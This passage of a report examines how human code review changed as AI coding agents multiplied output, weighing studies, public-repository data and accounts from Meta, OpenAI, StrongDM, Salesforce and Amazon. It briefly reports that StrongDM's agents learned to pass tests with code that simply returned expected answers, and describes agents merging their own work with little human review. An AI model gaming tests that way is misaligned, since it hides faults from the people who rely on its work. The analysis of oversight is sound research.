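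Woodruff, who writes a newsletter on software, had argued two days earlier that most teams approve changes with little scrutiny once output exceeds what they can review. After reading the study, Woodruff withdrew the claim and concluded that the typical firm responds by "reading harder". The longer approval times and additional comments support that conclusion, but the labour estimates support it less. Review labour rose by 43% and lines of code by 44%, so reviewers spent about as much time per line as before, and roughly 6% more per pull request. These ratios are rough because they combine separate estimates, but they suggest that much of the 56% delay was waiting rather than reading. Changes waited about 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and more of them needed revision, which returned them to their authors and then to the reviewer's queue.

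Firms would have trouble shortening the review queue by hiring. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and new employees need time to learn it. About 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but humans still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments.

Jellyfish's customers are probably not typical because, as Woodruff points out, a company that pays to analyse its engineering is likely to be more disciplined than most. Jellyfish also has a commercial interest in the subject, although it reviewed the manuscript only to check for proprietary information. In a post about the first version of the study, which covered 500 companies, Jellyfish wrote that customers' pull requests were moving through faster. But by August, Chen and Stratton were reporting that review took longer after firms adopted agents.

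### The simulation to 2031

Chen and Stratton also built a model of software production in which AI makes coding faster but can lower the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. In their simulation of the next five years, if review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%.

A firm would produce 4.4 times its present output in the faster scenario and 1.6 times in the slower one, a ratio of about 2.8. This ratio estimates how much a company could gain over a competitor if human review no longer slowed it down, and it grows as coding gets faster. The figures come from a model and are not a forecast based on observed trends.

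The gain depends on how fast review becomes, and a firm could speed it up in very different ways. It could write smaller changes, test them better and give reviewers tools that help them understand a change sooner. Or it could approve more changes automatically and set a target for time to merge. Woodruff worries that a manager who watches only the time to approval can't tell these approaches apart, because that time falls either way. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, overall waiting times improved in early 2026 even though changes that got a review with comments still took longer than they had before the surge.

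### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed AI-assisted work further, until users could install it. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tool between 2022 and 2026. Because AI use had become so widespread that they could hardly find comparable non-users, they matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI.

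They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own until a task is done. For a developer who had adopted all three, the increases were:

| Stage | Increase after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times the earlier level |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times, or +180% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
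| Projects worked on | 1.5 times, or +50% |
| Releases | 1.3 times, or +30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two from the rate at which the gains shrink. The higher the elasticity, the more easily a firm can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as with car bodies and engines, where extra bodies are useless without engines. At 0.25, if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI-written code, a firm would shift its mix of the two by only about 2.5%.

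The standard formula for such a production stage shows what this implies. Let X be the code that arrives from the stage before and H the human effort applied to it, both equal to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight for the sake of illustration. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to an exponent of 1 − 1/0.25, or −3, so output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold raises output by just under 26%. Adding even more code can't raise output by more than 26%, because human effort is by then the only constraint. If code and human effort both double, output doubles.

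The estimate supports the claim that output outgrows human capacity, but it combines code review with other human work, such as merging features into a product and preparing a release. Demirer and colleagues inferred the estimate from the shrinking gains and did not time anyone at work. Developers may also have put more into each release, so the 30% may understate the growth in finished software.

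The model also assumes that a person still reviews each pull request that an autonomous agent writes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people no longer reviewed about a third of all pull requests. If a firm stops requiring human effort at some stage, a low elasticity at that stage no longer limits its output. The estimate therefore describes how much keeping people in the process limits output, and a firm could read it as a reason to remove them.

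Demirer and colleagues examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New applications had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any. A firm that skipped review to release more software would gain little if nobody used the additional software. This matters less for company software, which the study mostly leaves out and which customers have often already agreed to buy.

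### Review effort and coverage

He and colleagues found that a smaller share of changes got a human review, while Chen and Stratton estimated that firms spent 43% more labour on review. The two results are compatible because Chen and Stratton's figure measures the total time people spend on review, which can rise as output grows even if they review a smaller share of changes.

For example, in the scaled-down version of He and colleagues' figures above, people reviewed 89 pull requests at the start and 211 at the end, an increase of 137%. The share they reviewed still fell from 89% to 68%, because the total number of pull requests grew by 210%.

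The labour estimate from the 655 firms is consistent with either a rise or a fall in coverage, the share of pull requests that are reviewed. Suppose a firm receives 100 pull requests a week and reviews 90 of them for half an hour each, or 45 hours in total. After it adopts agents, it receives about 136 pull requests and spends 43% more time on review, or about 64.4 hours. If each review still takes half an hour, the firm can review about 129 of the 136, and coverage rises to 95%. If the code is harder to follow and each review takes 40 minutes, it can review only about 97, and coverage falls to 71%. Approval times do not show whether coverage rose or fell either, because they exist only for changes that a person or an automated tool approved.

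Comments per change rose by 39% at the 655 firms, while at the single company the share of changes with a commented human review nearly halved. Both can be true because an average can rise while comments become concentrated on fewer changes. For example, if four changes out of ten get two comments each, the average is 0.8 per change, but if two get six each, it is 1.2. Something like this may have happened at the company, where He and colleagues found that the average number of human comments on a developer's pull requests increased after the target, even as the share with a commented review fell. A firm that wants to know whether its reviews are still thorough should therefore count the changes that got no comments.

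Some of the disagreement between the studies is probably real. Pull requests rose by 36% at the average firm and by 210% at the single company. A firm can absorb a 36% increase by having its engineers write less and review more, and Chen and Stratton's labour estimates suggest that firms did so. The single company would have needed more than three times as many review hours to keep its old coverage with the same time per review. If this explains the difference, coverage will stay roughly steady at most firms until their output grows much further. Comparing coverage at the fastest-growing firms in the Jellyfish data, measured by output, with coverage at the rest could test this explanation.

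The single company also offered unusually favourable conditions for AI, with many new projects, unlimited tool budgets and a public target. He and colleagues treat their results on output as an upper bound, not an industry average. The target may have mattered less than it appears to, because output barely moved when the chief technology officer announced it and rose as individual developers adopted the tools. An average over 655 firms, by contrast, can hide differences between them. If a tenth of the firms had stopped reviewing most of their code while the others reviewed more carefully, the average could still show slower reviews with more comments.

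Both studies concern companies. The public repositories show that coverage need not fall when developers use agents.

### Reverts, bug reports and rare failures

Neither study found a drop in quality. At the single company, the share of reverts declined slightly while coverage fell. At the 655 firms, bug reports per developer did not change significantly while review labour rose. Woodruff takes the second result as a sign that reviewers are catching the additional faults in AI-written code. But quality also did not worsen at the single company, which was removing reviewers, so stable quality alone is not evidence that human review is working.

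These results could mean that AI reviewers caught what the absent humans would have caught, or that many of the skipped reviews would have found nothing. If so, the company was right to skip them under the break-even rule. The measures may also be too coarse to detect the damage. Bug reports depend partly on how much software reaches users, and at the 655 firms finished work had grown by only about 14%.

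He and colleagues tried a more direct test. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another kind of pull request. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These authors were busier overall, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the extra bug fixes are not clear evidence of faulty code. The test also cannot show whether a fix concerned the code the author had just merged, because the data do not record which files each change touched.

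The number of reverts can also grow while the share of changes reverted stays stable. With AI use, pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level and reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times, so the revert rate fell even though engineers were undoing more changes.

Severe errors would hardly show up in either measure. Suppose that one pull request in 10,000 contains a severe error and that skipping review doubles the rate. Over 50,000 pull requests, the company would then have ten severe errors instead of five. If it normally reverts 1% of pull requests, reverting all five additional errors would raise the number of reverts from about 500 to about 505. A security hole that nobody discovers for a year would not appear at all. At the single company, review coverage was lowest just as the data ended, which left little time to discover such errors.

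Records of outages and security breaches would be more informative, especially if they showed whether a person had reviewed the change that caused each incident. He and colleagues had no such records, and Chen and Stratton's paper contains no incident data, according to Woodruff. The closest evidence comes from one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, in which an engineer said that AI-generated commits had caused outages at the engineer's company and that it now requires a senior colleague to approve any AI-written code.

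## Measurements in public code repositories

Anyone can read the review history of a public repository, so researchers can count reviews across thousands of projects instead of relying on one company's records. In one dataset of agent-written pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, people commented on 16% of them. In another, people reviewed about 88% of those merged in February 2026. The figures differ partly because practice changed in between, and partly because the researchers covered different agents and projects and defined review differently.

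### Pull requests with no recorded review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents. They looked at popular repositories, meaning those with at least 100 GitHub stars.

| Recorded review | Agent pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
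| By people and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |
| Total | 33,596 | 100% |

People took part in 5,350 of the 12,975 reviews. The paper's text says that 40% of reviewed pull requests had both human and AI reviewers, but the share calculated from its counts is 31%.

Someone may have looked at a pull request without leaving a record. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed only if it had a comment, so the first row includes those approved without one. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the same rule would have put human coverage before the surge in output at 39% instead of 89%. The total also includes pull requests that were never merged and so never took effect.

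Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 agent pull requests from opening to merging or closing and found that people did almost all of the merging. Whoever merges a change can read it first, but the log does not record whether they did. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the person who submitted the change also merged it in 78% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 58% of human-written ones.

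A human comment does not prove that someone evaluated the code. In Duma and colleagues' data, 28% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, for example to fix a style error. Their category for ordinary human review also includes "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

### The mix of agents and projects

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote 65% of the pull requests in this part of AIDev. Averages over the dataset therefore mostly reflect how people used Codex in the first months after its release. Chung and Hassan found that 76.5% of Codex pull requests were merged or closed with no recorded review step, compared with 34.6% for Cursor, a rival tool.

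For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers manually inspected 364 merged agent pull requests for signs that a reviewer had edited the code directly or given feedback that led to changes. They found such signs in 29 of 49 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot and in 25 of 107 by Devin, another agent, but in only one of 167 by Codex. If Copilot's share of a dataset grew and Codex's shrank, average human involvement would rise even if no team changed how it handled either agent's pull requests.

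The low overall rate of human participation in reviewing agent-written pull requests seems to come more from the kind of project than from reviewers treating agents' code differently. In repositories for which AIDev also has human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Subtracting these repositories from Duma and colleagues' totals leaves about 24,000 agent-written pull requests in other projects, where people took part in reviewing only 10%. Some of these other projects may have a single active developer with no colleague to ask for a review.

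*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a much larger gap between AI-assisted and other work. Among merged pull requests from contributors who owned none of a project's code, 87% of the AI-assisted ones received no human feedback, compared with 23% of the others. The two findings are compatible if the AI-assisted work went mainly to projects that review few pull requests of any kind.

### The recovery in coverage

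*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* uses data from a longer period. The researchers selected 3,000 repositories from 16,317 that had at least ten stars and pull requests from both people and agents. They balanced the sample by repository activity and by agents' share of that activity, and retrieved the full history of 2,860 repositories. In this sample, the share of agent pull requests merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the rate of about 14% for pull requests from people.

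AIDev mostly covers the beginning of that period. Of the pull requests Chung and Hassan analysed, 94% date from April to September 2025. Duma and colleagues published their 61% figure in May 2026, but it largely reflects practice from before the recovery.

Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review also fell, from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Projects that skipped some reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without human review, 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates were between 8% and 14% for every type. These projects seem to have chosen which agent changes to review based on risk, since a faulty test usually does less harm than a faulty product.

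The researchers did not establish why coverage rose. Teams may have become more careful after bad experiences, or the mix of agents may have shifted away from Codex. Every project in the sample used agents, so there is no comparison group.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* provides newer figures, up to June 2026, from 2,135 repositories of organisations that develop AI. Many of these organisations are companies. The researchers separated out 42 high-volume accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their monthly counts and review rates combine as follows:

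| Source of merged pull requests | Human coverage, early 2024 | Human coverage, June 2026 | Share of merged pull requests, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected | 78% | 79% | 66% |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected | – | 71% | 19% |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| All | 76% | 68% | 100% |

Coverage for ordinary accounts as a whole barely changed, from 77.5% to 77.1%. The overall rate fell because high-volume accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 5% to 15%, while people reviewed a smaller proportion of those accounts' work. The researchers defined these accounts by volume alone, so some may run simple scripts rather than AI agents.

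The decline also depends on which projects are in the sample. Among 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, coverage was about 76% in early 2024 and 78% in June 2026. These established projects kept reviewing as agents arrived, so the decline came from projects that joined the sample or became active later. Some tools leave no trace in the code they write, so the split between AI and non-AI work is less reliable than the totals, and the 17% of submitted pull requests with detectable AI use in spring 2026 is a minimum.

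### Who counts as an independent reviewer

Before agents, at least two people normally knew a reviewed change: its author and its reviewer. When an agent writes the code, the developer who gave it the task may be the only person to read the result. The *3100 Opinions* data show how common this is:

| People in the review discussion | Agent pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
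| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is a tool, the developer who invoked it is the author, and someone else reviewed 25.4% of agent pull requests (4.6% plus 20.8%), compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent is the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer. Adding the 40.1% of agent pull requests that only the developer reviewed raises the rate to 65.5%. The same records could therefore be cited to claim that independent review has nearly halved or that it has grown by more than a third.

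The developer who instructed the AI can count as a reviewer because they did not write the code and can still reject it. However, they chose the task and probably want it finished, and if they misunderstood something when writing the instructions, they may make the same mistake in their review. A colleague would be more likely to notice that the change solves the wrong problem. The developer's check therefore counts towards review coverage but does not replace a second person's.

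Software settings can also accidentally determine whether a review counts. *Comprehension Audits* excludes authors' reviews of their own pull requests, so a review by the developer who invoked an agent counts if the agent opened the pull request from its own account, but not if it used the developer's account.

The figure in the first row of the table is far above the 12% for February 2026 because it averages over the whole period and gives every project equal weight, so it describes the typical project rather than the typical pull request. For example, if one project leaves 9 of its 90 pull requests unreviewed and another leaves 8 of its 10, their pooled rate is 17%, but the average of their two rates is 45%.

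### Evidence on depth

The recovery in coverage does not show how closely people read. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. These people approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The rise was smaller between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last.

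Yu and colleagues checked two simple explanations for the change. Agent pull requests did not become shorter, so easier work does not explain it. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

A third explanation, that reviewers approved more because the code was better, is harder to exclude. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They favour habituation, in which reviewers grow used to approving and look less carefully, because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong will approve without comment however carefully they read.

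*3100 Opinions* presents this result as the opposite of its own, but both can be right, because the share of pull requests that get reviewed can rise while each reviewer examines less. Yu and colleagues studied only reviews that took place, so their data don't show what share of pull requests went unreviewed.

*Comprehension Audits* also found less commenting. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with no detected AI use, and to 36% for those with detected AI use. Much of this decline comes from longer pull requests. The monthly figures imply that reviewers left about 1.45 comments on each reviewed pull request without detected AI use in early 2024 and about 1.13 in spring 2026, a fall of 22%. Over the same period, the average length grew from roughly 370 changed lines to 600. These line counts include automatically generated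 files, which few people would read closely, so the fall in comments per line may exaggerate the loss of attention.

### Pull requests that only AI reviewed

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 pull requests with review comments from the AIDev dataset. Their main comparison covers pull requests that received comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Projects merged 45% of those with comments only from AI reviewers (127 of 281) and 68% of those with comments only from people (804 of 1,176). Excluding those still open, the rates were 56% and 76%.

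Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI should assist human reviewers and not replace them. Their comparison cannot establish this, because maintainers choose which pull requests to review. They may review the promising ones themselves and leave unwanted ones with only an automatic AI comment. The gap could then appear even if human and AI reviews were equally good.

Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest that poor AI comments lead people to abandon pull requests. In 59 of the 98 AI-only pull requests that projects closed without merging, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem. But the researchers did not analyse the comments on the 127 that projects merged, which may have been just as poor.

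The AI reviewers in this dataset commented on pull requests but never approved or rejected one on their own. The merge rates are therefore weak evidence about automated review, in which the AI decides whether to merge.

A high merge rate also does not prove good review, since a careless reviewer could merge everything. Later repairs are a better measure. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human-written ones. The information recorded at merging differed little between pull requests that later needed a fix and those that did not, so a company's review statistics would probably be of little help in predicting such faults.

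### What volunteers' records show about commercial pressure

A volunteer who runs out of time can leave a pull request unanswered. In the data that Chung and Hassan started from, 2,107 of Copilot's 4,971 pull requests (42%) had no recorded merge or closure. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Respondents said they were more likely to postpone or reject agent pull requests that lacked a clear purpose, evidence of testing or someone who took responsibility for the code. Some projects also limit in advance what they will accept.

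Companies are rarely as free as public projects to leave agents' work unmerged. A firm that pays for agents and assigns them tasks has already decided it wants the work, and leaving it unmerged wastes money and may delay a product. In a public project, review coverage can stay high because unreviewed work waits or is abandoned. This is a counterexample to the claim that organisations cut review before they slow output, but it comes from a setting where delay usually does little harm.

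The recovery in coverage therefore counts against the idea that agents alone make people stop reviewing. It is much weaker evidence of what a firm would do if reviewing made it lose customers. The repositories of AI developers are the closest test of this, since many belong to companies in a fiercely competitive industry, and the established repositories maintained their coverage. But a company's public code may be under less deadline pressure than its private products, and outsiders can see when nobody has reviewed it. At He and colleagues' company, whose code was private, coverage fell by 21 percentage points.

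A more direct test would compare company-owned and volunteer-run repositories whose output had grown equally fast. If review coverage fell only in the company-owned ones, commercial pressure would be the more likely cause. Workload would better explain an equal decline in both.

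## Company accounts and surveys of reduced code review

Several companies have published accounts of how they changed code review as AI output grew. Unlike activity records, these accounts include the companies' reasons, but each company chose what to disclose. The engineers who built Meta's automated review system also wrote the report on its safety. OpenAI sells the coding agent that it describes using. Amazon sells AI coding tools and disputes reports that AI caused its outages. Vendors of software for reviewing code or measuring engineers' work produced or sponsored much of the survey data.

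### How Meta merges changes without human review

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves and merges some changes with no human reviewer. In the year before the report, changes per developer rose by 51% and the average change merged by a person doubled in length, which would mean about three times as many lines per developer. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. Reviewers got to a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

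RADAR first checks where a change came from and what it touches. It excludes open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting law, and changes that need additional reviews. An engineer's own change qualifies only if the engineer has a suitable role and belongs to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when a system fails.

A machine-learning model then scores the change for how likely it is to cause a production incident (a failure in software already in use). Meta expresses the cut-off as a percentile. At the 5th percentile, the default for engineers' own changes, only the safest 5% continue to the next stage. The usual cut-off for changes from AI agents is the 20th percentile, or the 50th for routine AI tasks with a good safety record. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own cut-offs, and one has effectively switched off the score for automated changes and relies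 on the next stage.

In that stage, a language model checks the code for safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and for signs of risk, such as logic errors or security holes. It can approve a change only if every part is of a safe kind and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk sends the change to a person. Automatic checks, including tests, must also give an acceptable result before Meta merges the change.

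Human involvement after that depends on who or what wrote the change:

| Origin of the change | Additional conditions | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed rule | Meta approves the program once; no AI reads each change | None required for each change |
| Program that uses AI to write changes | Meta vets the program's set-up | A person can reject the change during a delay before it lands |
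| AI agent following a prewritten task description | 60 days without an incident, few reverts, a daily limit on changes | A person can reject the change during a delay before it lands |
| Engineer | Checks for forbidden phrases and files | After landing, or not at all if the change passes a stricter test |

RADAR combines risk-based review with automated review. An engineer who writes a change probably knows what it does, but an AI agent's change can land without anyone having read it.

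### What RADAR's results can show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. The changes it landed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

RADAR is designed to pick the safest changes, so these rates don't show that human review was unnecessary. Its risk score alone could produce a large gap in incident rates. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes then have six times the average incident rate (60 ÷ 10) and the others have 0.44 times the average (40 ÷ 90), so flagged changes are 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident, even if both groups get identical review. RADAR's cut-offs are stricter than this, and its other filters remove more of the risk.

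A fair test would be to send a random half of the changes that RADAR is ready to approve to human reviewers and compare the incidents in the two halves. Meta has enough changes to do this, since RADAR has handled as many as 25,000 in a day. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. A footnote gives more direct evidence. Experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, human review would have added little for these changes, but the experts were judging in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed.

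The rates may also make RADAR look safer than it is, because their denominator is all the changes it reviewed, including the 38% it did not land. If none of those reached the codebase, the rates among landed changes would be about 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would be roughly half that of other changes, not a third, and the incident rate would still be only about one thirty-first.

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A 100% reduction would bring the time to zero, so the figure can't be literal. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) interprets it as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, which would be a reduction of about 77%. Some of the difference probably comes from the changes themselves, since simple ones would close sooner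 under any system.

Meta later raised one of the risk cut-offs from the 25th percentile to the 50th, doubling the share of changes that could pass it. Afterwards RADAR approved 60% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser threshold increased automation without making the code less safe, but they don't give the earlier approval rate or separate safety figures for the changes that only the new threshold let through.

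An average can hide those changes. Suppose the safest quarter of changes cause one incident per 100,000, the next quarter cause five, and the riskier half cause 150. With the cut-off at the 50th percentile, the automated changes average three incidents per 100,000, still one fiftieth of the rate for the others. But the newly admitted quarter is five times as risky as the first. Under the break-even rule, Meta's decision should depend on whether human review of that second quarter would be worth its cost, which can't be determined from the overall average.

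Review coverage can also fall after the initial decision to automate, because a company can remove thousands more changes from human review by altering one setting, the threshold. Adams and colleagues recommend starting with a cautious threshold and relaxing it as confidence grows. But a good record at the old threshold is limited evidence about the riskier changes that would skip human review under the new one.

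Reviewers also learn how the code works by reading it. Adams and colleagues think that RADAR currently reduces this learning only slightly, because its changes differ from those that people usually review, but they warn that the loss could grow as automation expands. Houck adds that review teaches junior engineers how experienced colleagues think.

### OpenAI's case for optional review

Meta kept human review for its riskier changes, but a small team at OpenAI made it optional for every change. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes five months in which OpenAI's agent Codex wrote every line of a new internal product, about a million in all. Three engineers, later seven, directed it and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The pull requests averaged about 670 lines, and the team merged 3.5 per engineer per day, so reviewing them all would have required each engineer to read some 2,300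 lines a day.

The team handed nearly all review to agents. Codex checks its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and revises the code until they approve it. Engineers let it run the application, record videos of bugs and read the logs so that it could test whether a fix worked. It often merges its own pull requests. Lopopolo says people remain involved by setting priorities and validating outcomes, but this doesn't require anyone to examine each change.

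Few checks can block a merge in the workflow Lopopolo describes. He argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where throughput is low.

When throughput is high, waiting is a bigger problem because each delayed change can hold up others, but high throughput doesn't make mistakes less harmful. A mistake is easy to correct if someone notices it quickly and undoing the change also undoes the harm. This is usually true of a misplaced button in a test version. But if a change deletes customers' records or exposes their passwords, an agent may repair the code in minutes without recovering the records or making the passwords secret again.

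Suppose waiting for each review costs a team $200 in delayed work, 2% of changes are faulty, and a reviewer catches 60% of the faults. Under the break-even rule, review pays for itself only if an uncaught fault costs more than 200 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about $16,700. Few faults in an internal trial would cost that much, but a fault in a payment system easily could. OpenAI's product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, so it was close to the best case for skipping review.

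Even there, the engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote their standards into the repository and set agents to look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo reports no defect rates. The team itself estimates that the project took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, and it doesn't yet know how such a codebase will hold up over several years.

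*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the rule of the AI team at StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to other companies' systems, as "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents learned to pass them with code that simply returned the expected answer. It now keeps descriptions of what users should be able to do, often outside the codebase, where agents can't rewrite them to fit the code. An AI judges what share of trial runs would satisfy a user. The team also built copies of services such as Slack and Jira so it can run thousands of trials an hour without using the real services.

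Testing of this kind is much more than removing a reviewer and putting nothing in their place, but it covers only behaviour that somebody thought to describe, and attackers look for what was left out. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that a team building security software has come to treat human review as an obstacle rather than a safeguard. OpenAI's reasoning suits such a product poorly, since an intruder may exploit a flaw before anyone corrects it. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or breaches, and his account promotes the team's tools.

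### Salesforce keeps the reviewer

Salesforce, a maker of business software, had a milder version of the same problem. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that its code volume grew by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews took longer each quarter, except for the largest pull requests, where review time stopped rising or fell. Reviewers still approved these changes, but Appajodu and Boyapati took the flat or falling review times as a sign that reviewers had stopped engaging with them properly.

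Salesforce responded with an internal AI-assisted review tool, Prizm, which groups related edits scattered across many files so that a reviewer can see the purpose of a change instead of reading one file after another. It adds information from earlier defects and design decisions, and flags possible security holes with an explanation for each. A person still decides whether to approve the change. Appajodu and Boyapati wanted to preserve what Salesforce calls its "second-pair-of-eyes guarantee", which is also a useful promise for a company that handles other firms' customer data.

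They don't report whether reviewers caught more faults or spent longer on large changes after Prizm arrived. A reviewer who trusts the tool's summary might read even less of the code. Their account is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that Prizm solves it, because a company has little reason to invent such a problem.

Salesforce may have kept its reviewers partly because its code output grew only moderately. Output grew by about as much at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, which put more labour into review. Lines of code per developer roughly tripled at Meta, as did pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied, and both companies let some changes through without human review. These cases fit the idea that companies maintain review coverage when output grows moderately and reduce it when output multiplies, though Salesforce and Meta also differ in their customers,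 tools and testing.

### Amazon and the return of human sign-off

Amazon is the best-known company reported to have restored human checks after failures, but it disputes important parts of the reports. In December 2025, an interruption in one region affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times attributed the interruption to AI, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, a user error that it said could happen with any tool. Amazon said it nevertheless added safeguards afterward, including "mandatory peer review for production access". The wording suggests that a colleague must approve access to live systems, which is not the same as reading each code change.

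In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. During the longest, which lasted six hours, customers could not check out or see prices. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports this account and Amazon's denial that any such approval is required.

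Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, reviewing AI-written code would not have prevented the outages, although a colleague might have questioned the engineer's action.

The internal documents described in the press are harder to reconcile with the company's position. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter, and the second did not. Amazon may have removed the reference to hide an embarrassing cause or to correct a mistake. CNBC reported on a note in which Treadwell acknowledged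 that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, also reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews before deploying a change. Both this report and Amazon's denial could be true if the rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not AI had helped write it.

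There is fairly good evidence that Amazon temporarily tightened review of critical retail systems, but weaker evidence that AI-written code made this necessary. Either way, the episode fits the break-even rule because the outages immediately cost Amazon sales, engineers could trace them to particular actions, and the reported response concentrated on the systems where another failure would cost the most.

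The debate inside Amazon continued after the outages. In June, the company's top security engineer argued that human approval of AI actions was failing because people are inconsistent, as Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*.

Other companies restore review more selectively. After its outages, the firm in Chen and Stratton's interviews required senior approval for AI-written code. Harjot Gill, chief executive of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, says in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…* (Kerner, 2026) that the company ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, the company sends that engineer's work to human reviewers until their record improves. RADAR has a similar rule for AI tasks, and it can permanently bar a task that has caused an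 incident from landing changes automatically.

Such rules make it easier to reverse a cut in review, but only after someone has detected a failure and traced it to its source. They offer little protection against a severe error, which may do most of its harm the first time it occurs.

### What engineers report in surveys

The same article by Kerner reports a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher and events organiser for engineering leaders. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed every part. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and benefits if companies conclude that they need better review tools. The main answers were:

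| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
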